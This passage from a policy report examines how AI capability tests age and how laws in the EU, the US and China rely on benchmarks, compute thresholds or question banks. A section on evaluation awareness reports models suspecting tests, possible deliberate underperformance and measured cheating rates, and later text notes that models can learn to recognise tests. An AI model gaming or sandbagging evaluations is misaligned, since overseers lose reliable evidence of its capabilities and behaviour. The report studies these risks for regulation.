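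The scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but the test has already started to go out of date. By the time Epoch finished its write-up, newer models had probably trained on the human researchers' paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, and Epoch believes this was mainly because it remembered the published method. Epoch plans to repeat the exercise and will need a recent discovery that the next models have not seen. The first version used only one discovery, so a model's failure on it is weak evidence of how that model would do on a different research problem.

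### Evaluation awareness and cheating

Evaluation awareness undermines tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. Tests of behaviour are meant to show what a model would choose to do, such as whether it would exceed its permissions to finish a job. If the model suspects a test, its good behaviour may show only how it acts when it thinks people are watching. But a model that completes the task in a test of ability has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the situation. Awareness undermines these tests only if the model deliberately does worse than it could.

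AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a kind of behaviour test, in 96 percent of cases. This does not show that the model's good behaviour was a pretence, because a model can consider the possibility without acting on it. But it leaves evaluators with very few cases for comparison in which the model gave no sign of suspicion. The figure is not direct evidence about the same model's biology or hacking scores.

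In a test of ability, cheating is an error that evaluators have to remove, but a test of behaviour can measure it deliberately. Gray Swan, a security company, does this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which covers 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

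How often a model cheats depends on the task and on what the model can access, so evaluators cannot subtract Gray Swan's rates from scores on other tests. METR instead uses software to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them and correct the scores. This is partly why a time-horizon measurement that could in theory take a day usually takes at least one to two weeks.

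## Which AI rules depend on a named test, score or number?

Few binding rules name any of the tests described so far. When a binding rule does use a number, it is usually the number of computing operations used to train a model, which lawmakers treat as a rough sign of ability. Rules based on measured performance include a non-binding European proposal, a classified American process, and a Chinese standard that mostly checks the content of a chatbot's answers.

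### The EU's "systemic risk" category

Article 51 of the EU AI Act defines which general-purpose AI models have "systemic risk". Since August 2025, developers of these models have had extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, but the classification does not ban the models.

A model falls into the category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(1) requires this to be assessed with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but does not specify a benchmark. The European Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific advisers.

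Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Because this is only a presumption, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria for models that the European Commission itself designates: the number of parameters, the training data, the computation, the kinds of input and output, the results of benchmarks and evaluations, the model's reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end-users. Only the criterion on reach includes a figure. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The criterion on evaluations also covers a model's autonomy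 and the tools it can use, and the Commission's help desk advises that these can be decisive.

Under a recital (an introductory explanatory passage) in the EU AI Act, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. The number of business users predicts how many people a fault would affect, but not whether the model could help someone attack a network. The open-ended criteria have gone out of date less than the figures because the Commission can consider a new cyber range or uplift study without changing the annex. It can also amend the thresholds, but only through a formal legal act.

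### Computation thresholds

American rules have mostly used a threshold ten times higher than Europe's.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | in force, as a presumption |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| California Senate Bill 1047 | 10^26 | the governor vetoed it in 2024 |
| California Senate Bill 53 | 10^26 | in force |
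| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^26 | federal draft |

Computation has practical advantages over a capability test. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that developers can measure it and know it before training starts, and that reaching the threshold requires expensive hardware. A count of operations also has no maximum, so it cannot saturate, and a model cannot lower it by underperforming on a test.

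But the same count can indicate different levels of risk in different years. De Mooy lists three reasons: a developer can arrange its training to stay under the threshold, better algorithms get more ability from the same computation, and further training after the main run can add abilities with little extra computation. She concludes that computation can be used to screen for risk but doesn't define it.

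In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A rule that covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would therefore have missed some of the most capable models in the world. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training computation had typically been too high, so outsiders could easily have misjudged which models crossed a legal threshold.

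His statement is weaker evidence against the European threshold of 10^25 operations, because a model trained with fewer than 10^26 may still have used more than 10^25. That may change as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues, who built the common scale for benchmarks described earlier, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^25 after about 15 months.

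The leading companies may stay above that line anyway if they keep increasing the computation they use. Models that fall below it will more often come from companies a year or two behind, which can reach an older level of ability with much less computation. These models can still be dangerous, because a model that can break into a company network can still do so after better models exist.

In Europe, the Commission can still designate a model that falls below 10^25 operations. Without such a power, a rule with a computation threshold can't cover models below it.

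### A European proposal based on benchmark scores

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggested measuring ability directly. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which published it in October 2025 in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. The study is not Commission policy, as its disclaimer states, and it does not bind developers.

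The researchers proposed six public benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, GPQA-diamond has difficult science questions, MATH level 5 has the hardest problems from a mathematics set, and HumanEval tests short programming tasks. The other two are a small subset of SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, and a small subset of MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering. As a worked example, they ran 33 models on the first four.

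The method turns the four results into one score. The researchers first put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its spread. They then used principal components analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted combination of results along which the models differ most. They interpreted that combination as general ability. It accounted for 69 percent of the variation between models. With each benchmark result expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is:

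score = 3.27G + 2.60P + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

Here G is the result on GPQA-diamond, P on MMLU-Pro, M on MATH level 5 and H on HumanEval.

The four benchmarks have almost equal weight on the common scale, so a simple average would give much the same ranking. The researchers offer a simple-average version for regulators who want something easier to explain.

The next step is to choose a reference model on the borderline of the category and use its score as the threshold. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration gave a threshold of 0.99. Eight of the other 32 models scored higher, and Mistral Large scored only 0.05 below it.

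To save money, developers would run the tests in stages, starting with rule-out tests, where a low score means the model needs no further testing. A model that scored at least 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would go on to GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5, with illustrative cut-offs of 40 and 45 percent. Only models that cleared those would take the remaining tests.

The worked example shows how that can go wrong. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models of early 2025, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. With its score of 49.9 percent on MMLU-Pro, it would have been cleared at the first step of the staged procedure. Llama 2 7B, an old and weak model, has a score of 73.3 percent on MATH level 5, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. That score may be one of the few missing values the researchers filled in statistically.

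Hobbhahn and colleagues pointed out the DeepSeek failure themselves and called the exercise a proof of concept that a real regulator would have to do much more rigorously. Still, under any law built this way, a poor testing set-up can exempt a very capable model, and its developer would have little reason to complain.

The researchers also checked whether the ranking was stable by removing each benchmark in turn and comparing the old and new rankings using Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. Tau stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. When they kept only two benchmarks, it was between 0.80 and 0.88. They considered this sufficient for practical purposes.

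That is good evidence that the method can separate weak models from strong ones, but it is less reassuring about models near the threshold, where the legal decision is made. In their mildest noise test, the researchers added random errors of about 2.5 percentage points to each benchmark result. Under the formula, errors of that size typically change a model's score by about 0.13, more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

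#### How the proposal has aged

The study was already out of date when it was published, because its scores were from around February 2025, eight months earlier. The study notes that by July, OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference model.

Within about five months of publication, four of the six benchmarks had also lost most of their value for comparing frontier models. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model in the worked example, already scored 95.2 percent on MATH level 5 and 97.0 percent on HumanEval. In November 2025 Google reported 91.9 percent on GPQA-diamond for its Gemini 3 Pro model, and Burnham of Epoch AI estimated that GPQA stopped being useful at about that time. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified because it contained faulty and leaked tasks.

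Under the formula, a model with perfect results on all four benchmarks would score 4.90, and one with 95 percent on each would score 4.39. Once the best models are all in that range, they are spread over about half a point at most, compared with seven points for the models in the original example. Errors of 0.13 are then large enough to change the order of the leading models.

If a regulator left the threshold at GPT-4o's level, a model would need to average only about 61 percent on the four benchmarks to reach it. That could bring many small, cheap models into a category meant for the most advanced ones.

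Hobbhahn and colleagues anticipated a problem like this and recommended updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. They also recommended dropping any benchmark on which the three best models come within one percentage point of the maximum. Read strictly, the one-point rule would drop benchmarks too late. The best HumanEval score in their table was three points below the maximum, yet they thought the benchmark had plausibly stopped distinguishing between frontier models. They would let the regulator assume a lower maximum, for example where some questions are wrong, so the timing would depend a good deal on how willing the regulator was to do that.

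The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which creates a harder problem. The researchers acknowledge that some older models would drop out of the category as the threshold rises. This makes sense if the aim is to regulate the frontier, but much less sense if it is to prevent a particular harm, because an older model does not become safer when a better one appears.

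The proposal also measures general ability rather than danger. All four benchmarks in the example test knowledge, reasoning or programming, and none tests whether a model could help make a pathogen or carry out an attack. The researchers explicitly left open whether their method is suitable for classifying models as posing systemic risk. At most, a regulator could use it to choose which models to examine with dangerous-capability evaluations.

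### America's classified benchmarks

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order put the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of the determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.

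The order's wording leaves some doubt about what the NSA Director decides. Read literally, the "determination" is the choice of threshold. But the order names nobody else to decide whether a particular model has crossed it, so the Director probably decides that too.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer can also help to choose those partners, who may receive the model some time before the public launch.

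This order is an unusual test-naming rule because what happens to a model depends on benchmarks and a threshold that are not public. The order itself specifies only the subject, which is cyber capability, and who decides. The agencies can replace a saturated test without a new order, so they have more freedom than a legislature that has written a score into a statute. But the order's trigger does not cover biological weapons or automated AI research, however good the tests for those become.

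Nobody outside the classified process can say how well its benchmarks have aged. AISI expected Zero Energy, its hardest range, to last much longer than it did, which is a reason to doubt that they have aged well. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a pair of essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen was unsure whether the process could keep up with models that improve within months. He also warned that a model may look unremarkable when evaluators test it alone but become a powerful cyber tool once someone connects it to other software.

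#### How voluntary is it?

Formally, a developer can refuse to take part. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security points out that the order invokes no statute that would allow such a requirement, and argues that courts would quickly block one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria are narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

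Events in June made refusal look risky. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company's frontier models were unavailable for 19 days. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested the restriction. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only.

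The Center is a think tank critical of the administration, but the public record supports much of its argument. A company that has just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market has a strong reason to cooperate. But all of this happened before the agencies finished the framework in August. These events show what pressure the government can apply, but they don't show that a score on the classified benchmarks led to any of the decisions. The export controls drew their legal force from export law, not from the order.

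#### The dispute over secrecy

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. She said the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework was unclassified but unpublished.

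Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act four days later and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on. In the group's account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that officials are now choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. In *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, Gold (2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from both political sides had also asked the White House to publish the framework.

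The lawsuit has produced very little. In September the government handed over 132 pages, but Marcus found almost everything of interest blacked out (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The two sides then reached an agreement about key documents, but on 30 October the government declined to produce them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

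Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter withholding the records, which total 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI companies that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. The government cites national security, confidential business information and the privacy of internal deliberations, among other grounds, and says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of early November.

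The national-security exemption applies to classified information, so the letter is hard to reconcile with Constantin's report that the framework was unclassified. The public cannot tell whether the document contains classified passages, its status changed, or the August description was wrong.

Secrecy about the tests has a reasonable purpose. Ferren describes the order as an attempt to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers get comparable tools. A published list of the tasks that worry the NSA could help attackers or end up in training data, and a developer who knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. De Mooy, though critical of the process, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified.

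That argument is much weaker for the rest of the framework, which the government could publish without revealing any test questions. De Mooy points to export controls, under which the government has for decades published thresholds such as the length of encryption keys while keeping its own methods of assessment secret. For AI, it could similarly publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the possible outcomes. She argues that a developer should be able to predict before training ends whether its model will face review.

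The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, on its reading, the NSA Director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Publication alone would not fix this. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations independently, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money.

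The main weakness of a classified test is that it can have the same faulty questions and broken grading software as public tests, but fewer people can notice them. Independent assessors could look for these faults without making the test public, though this would take time and money.

It is also unclear whether the framework restricts what companies can share with other governments, a question Conner (2026) raised in October in *The Many Open Questions*. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra the following month, so any restriction evidently allowed at least some British testing.

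The American government's testers may also publish less. De Mooy cites a report that, days after the order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of models. If that is true, there were exceptions, because the centre's joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out later.

### China's question banks

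China has gone further than Europe or the United States in writing test sizes and pass marks into an official document. Its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* in February 2024. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The "T" means it is recommended, but it carries more weight in practice because companies have to complete a security assessment and register many public chatbots with the authorities, and the requirements guide that assessment.

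Under the 2024 document, a provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The risks include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable.

The provider also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. In random samples of at least 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The limit on unnecessary refusals stops a provider from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything remotely sensitive.

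These requirements mostly concern the content of answers rather than dangerous capabilities. Under the 2024 document, providers should also pay attention to longer-term risks, including models that deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. But the document sets no capability threshold for any of these.

A refusal test would be a poor substitute for a test of dangerous capabilities, because a model can refuse a dangerous request and still know how to answer it. The pass mark is also too low for severe harms. If a model answered 5 percent of forbidden requests, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, but a persistent attacker can reword a request that fails.

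The Chinese figures are easier to keep current than a named benchmark such as MMLU-Pro, because they set the size of the question bank and the pass mark but leave the questions to the provider, who can replace them without waiting for a new standard. High scores are also less of a problem, because every approved chatbot is meant to pass and the test doesn't have to rank the best models. But a provider who writes the questions may also train the model on them. A 95 percent refusal rate would then show that the chatbot handles those questions well, but would be weak evidence of how it handles new ones.

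## What is gained and lost when a rule names a test?

If a regulator chose the questions for China's chatbot tests, providers could no longer pick easy ones, but replacing a question would require an official procedure. Researchers who study regulation have examined similar trade-offs in food safety, chemical plants and car manufacturing.

### Three kinds of rule

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) classify rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in. A prescriptive rule, which they call technology-based, specifies what equipment to use or what steps to follow. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a maximum exposure to a chemical, and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. A management-based rule requires the firm to identify its own risks and plan how to control them. American meat processors, for example, have to find the points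 in production where contamination could occur, set limits for each and keep records for inspectors.

A process rule for AI is management-based. A test-naming rule combines the other two kinds, because it prescribes how to measure a model and attaches legal consequences to the result. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) notes that performance-based rules sometimes state the required result as a metric and sometimes only as a principle. "A model must not significantly help anyone build a biological weapon" is a principle, and it leaves open how to check whether a model complies, which a named test with a threshold would specify.

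Coglianese and Lazer argue that the government should favour performance-based rules when it can cheaply measure the outcome it cares about, and prescriptive rules when the regulated firms are similar and their technology is stable. They see the strongest case for management-based rules when measurement is expensive and the firms or their technology vary.

Frontier AI seems to fit that last description. Nobody can directly measure how much a model raises the chance of an attack, and the technology changes every few months. But Coglianese and Lazer also accept performance-based rules where the government can easily measure a proxy that closely tracks the outcome. A good dangerous-capability evaluation may be such a proxy until it saturates. On their account, naming a test could be the right choice when a law is passed and a poor one two years later.

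### The case for naming a test

The most obvious benefit of naming a test is certainty. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, compare a speed limit with an instruction to "drive at a reasonable speed". Drivers know in advance what speed would break the limit, and the police can check with a simple measurement. Similarly, a developer could run a named test during training, see which duties will apply and budget for the safeguards. The regulator could rerun the test and compare the numbers, without judging whether the developer's whole approach to safety was reasonable.

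A common test also makes results comparable. *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) argues that the lack of universally accepted benchmarks makes it hard for a single regulator to oversee many kinds of AI. A law that named a benchmark would supply one. Schuett and colleagues also warn that regulators who interpret broad principles can be biased or arbitrary, while a law that named a benchmark would treat all developers alike, at least formally.

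Naming a test also stops developers from choosing a flattering one. Suppose five tests would all be reasonable choices, and a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of looking safe on each. If the results are independent, the model has about a 67 percent chance of looking safe on at least one, and a developer who can choose which result to report will report that one. With a single compulsory test, the chance stays at 20 percent. Results from real tests are not independent, so choosing would help the developer less, but it would still help.

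Finally, somebody has to decide which errors are acceptable. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app that claims to detect skin cancer with 99.8 percent accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no cancer" could score about as well. Choosing a measure of accuracy therefore also means deciding how to weigh missed cancers against false alarms. The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy from high-risk systems and leaves the details to technical standards. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect those standards to leave the hardest choices to the companies.

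Lowering the threshold for dangerous capabilities reduces the risk to the public but blocks more legitimate research. If lawmakers set the threshold, voters can hold them responsible for that choice. This is a better argument for naming a threshold than for naming a test, because legislators are well placed to decide how much risk is acceptable but not to judge which virology questions measure it.

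### The case against

Schuett and colleagues accepted the general advantages of specific rules, but recommended keeping requirements for AI evaluations abstract for the time being. They argued that the science was young and that the best way to draw out a model's abilities changed quickly and differed between models, so overly specific requirements could soon become obsolete. They expected rules to become more specific as knowledge improved.

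They wrote this in mid-2024, and most of the public tests that companies then relied on have since saturated. They also assumed that governments have little expertise, which is less true now, at least in Britain, where AISI builds its own cyber ranges. But expertise has not kept tests from going out of date, as AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, showed.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has long warned about another problem, that firms learn to pass the test without achieving its purpose. In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), he called this "teaching to the test" and gave the example of American schools, where high-stakes testing led to the prosecution of about a dozen Atlanta educators for cheating. Unlike a school, a developer facing a dangerous-capability threshold usually wants a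 low score, and could get one by training the model to refuse or fail the questions in the named test without making it any less capable of helping with an attack.

A named test can also lead firms to neglect dangers the test leaves out. When American carmakers first designed airbags to meet a safety standard, the required test used dummies the size of an average adult man. The airbags inflated at speeds suited to that body, and killed children and smaller adults in minor accidents. Regulators later added dummies of other sizes. An AI law that named only a virology test could similarly lead a company with few testers to focus them on virology and neglect other ways its model could cause harm.

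Coglianese and Crum (2025) go further in *Leashes, not guardrails*, calling it unrealistic to regulate AI as a whole with uniform performance tests because AI has too many uses and changes too fast. They make an exception for narrow tasks. For example, regulators could test an AI-assisted braking system the same way as any other brakes. Their objection applies less to dangerous-capability evaluations, which cover only a few severe harms. But even one of those harms can come about in many ways, a problem that brake tests don't have.

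Naming a test may also discourage people from developing better ones. Coglianese and Lazer point out that when a rule requires a particular technology, firms lose their incentive to look for a cheaper or better one. If a law named a test, developers would build software to run it and testing companies would train staff to use it. Using a more informative test would then add expense with no legal benefit.

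Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, sees a similar danger in computation thresholds. Lawmakers chose them when larger training runs were driving progress, but companies then began to improve models by letting them reason for longer when answering. Caputo accepts that rules must be specific to mean anything, but warns that "overspecification can prove a trap" as technology changes. The argument about investment in tests is still mostly an analogy, because too few binding AI rules name capability tests for anyone to have measured the effect.

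None of this shows that the alternatives are better. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) advised governments to examine the alternatives just as closely, including how they would enforce them.

### Two clauses and one saturated test

How much harm an outdated test does depends on what the rule does with the score. Suppose that a law uses an invented test called T, which has 100 questions, and contains this clause:

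*A developer must apply safeguards to any model that scores 50 percent or more on T.*

Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that 20 of 100 models have a dangerous capability. When T is new, 19 of those 20 score at least 50 percent, and so do 8 of the other 80. Developers therefore have to apply safeguards to 27 models, 8 of them unnecessarily, and the rule does not cover one dangerous model.

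A few years later, T has saturated and all 100 models score above 90 percent. Developers now have to apply safeguards to every model, including the 80 that don't need them. Filters block legitimate research, small companies struggle to pay for the safeguards, and inspectors have to check 100 models instead of 27. But the rule still covers every dangerous model, so the outdated test has made it more cautious. These burdens might eventually persuade lawmakers to repeal the rule.

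Now suppose that the law contains a different clause:

*A developer need not carry out a new assessment if the model scores no higher on T than a model that the regulator has already cleared.*

The rule's purpose is sensible, since a full assessment can take months and many new models differ little from older ones. But suppose the regulator has carefully assessed Model A, found it safe and cleared it. A year later, Model B comes out and can carry out an attack that Model A cannot. On a harder test, Model A would score 40 percent and Model B 75 percent, so the developer would have to assess Model B. On test T, both score 97 percent because the last three questions are faulty. The developer can therefore release Model B without a new assessment and without breaking the rule.

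Small random variations in the score make little difference. If Model B happened to score 98 percent on one run, its developer would have to assess it. But if the developer may run the test three times and report the lowest score, and each run has an even chance of giving a score no higher than Model A's, Model B has a seven in eight chance of avoiding an assessment. Later models will also tend to score about 97 percent, however capable they are, so Model A's clearance could exempt most new models for as long as the law names T.

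The same saturated test causes unnecessary safeguards under the 50 percent clause and a missed danger under the comparison clause. The 50 percent clause imposes duties when a model scores high, so scores that are too high make it stricter. The comparison clause exempts a model that ties with an earlier one, and saturation produces ties. The comparison clause is simplified, but the code of practice for the EU AI Act also allows comparisons with an earlier model.

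Other faults in a test affect the two clauses differently:

| Fault | Safeguards at 50 percent or more | No new assessment if the score is no higher than a cleared model's |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Every model needs safeguards | A more dangerous model can tie and avoid assessment |
| Contamination | Harmless models may need safeguards | Unnecessary assessment if the new model has seen the questions; missed danger if the cleared model has |
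| Weak elicitation | A dangerous model can score too low and avoid safeguards | Missed danger if testers get too little out of the new model; unnecessary assessment if they got too little out of the cleared one |
| New capability profile | A model with an unmeasured dangerous skill can avoid safeguards | The same model can avoid assessment |

Contamination raises scores, so it makes the 50 percent clause more cautious. Under the comparison clause, its effect depends on which model has seen the questions. Suppose Model A would have scored 60 percent on an uncontaminated test but scored 80 percent because the questions were in its training data. If Model B has not seen them and scores 75 percent, it avoids an assessment even though it is better at the skill T measures.

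Weak elicitation is dangerous under both clauses, and developers have an incentive to allow it, because they can avoid duties by putting little effort into testing a new model. Requiring the same effort for both models would not be enough, because newer models tend to gain more from larger token budgets. With a small budget, an older Model A and a newer Model B might both score 60 percent, while with a large one Model A might score 65 percent and Model B 80 percent. Testing both with the small budget would hide the difference that the rule is meant to detect.

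If Model B has a new mix of capabilities, it might score lower than Model A on T and still be more useful to an attacker. If it also scored below 50 percent, neither clause would lead to action. A harmless skill could also raise a model's score and lead to safeguards or an assessment that the model doesn't need.

If lawmakers have to rely on a test that may saturate, it is safer to use high scores to impose duties than to use low or equal scores to remove them. But a rule that imposes duties at a high score still lets low-scoring models avoid them, so it needs good elicitation and a test that measures the right skills.

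### Vehicle emissions in Europe

European car regulation shows what can happen when a law relies on a fixed test. Manufacturers measured a new car's emissions by running it on rollers in a laboratory, following a set pattern of speeds called the New European Driving Cycle. In 2009 the EU used this test as the basis for limits on each manufacturer's average carbon dioxide emissions, with penalties for exceeding them. The controlled conditions made results repeatable and comparable. But regulators had last amended the cycle in the 1990s, and they did not start to replace it until 2017.

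Official average emissions from new cars fell from 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 119 in 2017, and they fell about three times as fast each year after the EU set the limits. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), a study by researchers at the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), compared the official figures with fuel records and road measurements for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. Real emissions were about 8 percent above the official figures in 2001 and 39 percent above them in 2017.

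Applying those gaps to the official averages suggests that real emissions fell by about 10 percent, from about 184 to 165 grams per kilometre, while official emissions fell by 30 percent. Drivers who record their fuel use may not be typical, but Tietge and colleagues found that the gap grew in all their samples. An earlier report in the series found that the gap grew sharply when manufacturers redesigned a model, which is consistent with them designing cars for the test.

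#### The Volkswagen scandal

A manufacturer could benefit from an unrealistic carbon dioxide test without cheating. The 2015 Volkswagen scandal, by contrast, involved deliberate deception about a different emission, nitrogen oxides. American regulators accused the company of programming its diesel cars to recognise laboratory test equipment. The cars met the American limit in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times as much on the road.

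Coglianese and Nash describe an earlier case in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. In the 1990s, makers of American truck engines programmed them to pass an emissions test and then pollute more on long journeys. The trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides. Despite this precedent, Volkswagen's deception lasted nearly seven years. According to the Regulatory Review article, regulators discovered it only because a small non-profit had paid a university researcher to test two of the company's cars on the road. Clean Energy Wire (2024) credits the ICCT's analysis with starting the scandal.

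Coglianese and Nash conclude that performance-based rules can only be as effective as the tests they rely on. Their cases also show that a regulator needs some way to check a test besides rerunning it, because a Volkswagen would have passed the official laboratory test again.

#### The replacement tests

The EU replaced the old laboratory cycle with a more realistic one, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure, which applied to new types of car from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later. For air pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, regulators also set limits that cars must meet in tests on real roads. They set no such limit for carbon dioxide. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported that the ICCT expected the new laboratory test to halve the carbon dioxide gap, but warned that new loopholes could let it grow again.

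The forecast was about right. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* gives the European Commission's figures for cars registered in 2021. Real emissions were 23.7 percent above the official figure for petrol cars and 18.1 percent above it for diesels. The Commission concluded that the new test had roughly halved the gap.

It is less clear whether the gap started growing again immediately. ICCT (2024) used German drivers' fuel records to estimate that the gap had reached 14.1 percent in 2022, up from about 8 percent in 2018. But TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, found that the gap in its own data shrank until 2022 and then began to grow. The best recent evidence comes from fuel meters that new cars have had to carry since 2021. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) analysed readings from about 8 million cars in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2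 values?* and found that, for cars other than plug-in hybrids, the gap grew only from 18 percent in 2021 to 19 percent in 2023.

Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a charged battery or on fuel, were a much bigger problem. Their real emissions averaged about five times the official figure in 2023, mainly because the test assumed that drivers would use electricity much more than they did. Updating the speeds in the driving cycle would not correct that assumption. A test that works fairly well for ordinary petrol cars can be badly wrong about a car that works differently, and an AI test can be wrong in the same way about a model with a new capability profile.

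#### Where the comparison fails

The car tests are better evidence for the argument about training to the test than for the one about saturation. A carbon dioxide test can keep distinguishing cleaner cars from dirtier ones until cars emit nothing. The old test became misleading because manufacturers adapted to it, not because engines had become too clean for it to measure.

Car engines also change much more slowly than AI models. The carbon dioxide gap took 16 years to grow from 8 to 39 percent, while models took about 20 months to master Cybench, the set of hacking exercises. A legislature that updated an AI test as slowly as the EU updated its driving cycle would be several generations of models behind.

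Regulators can also compare a car's official emissions with what it emits on the road. Naming one test made this easier, because it gave researchers an official figure for every car to compare with real fuel use. Nobody has an equivalent measurement of how much a model helps people build biological weapons. Attacks are rare, and a regulator cannot wait for them to happen. An AI test could therefore become as misleading as the old driving cycle without anyone being able to calculate the gap between its results and the real risk.

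Finally, the law can forbid engineers to install software that recognises an emissions test, as American law already did before the Volkswagen scandal. Such a ban would be less useful for AI, because a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to.

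## Do rules that require only a testing process avoid the problem?

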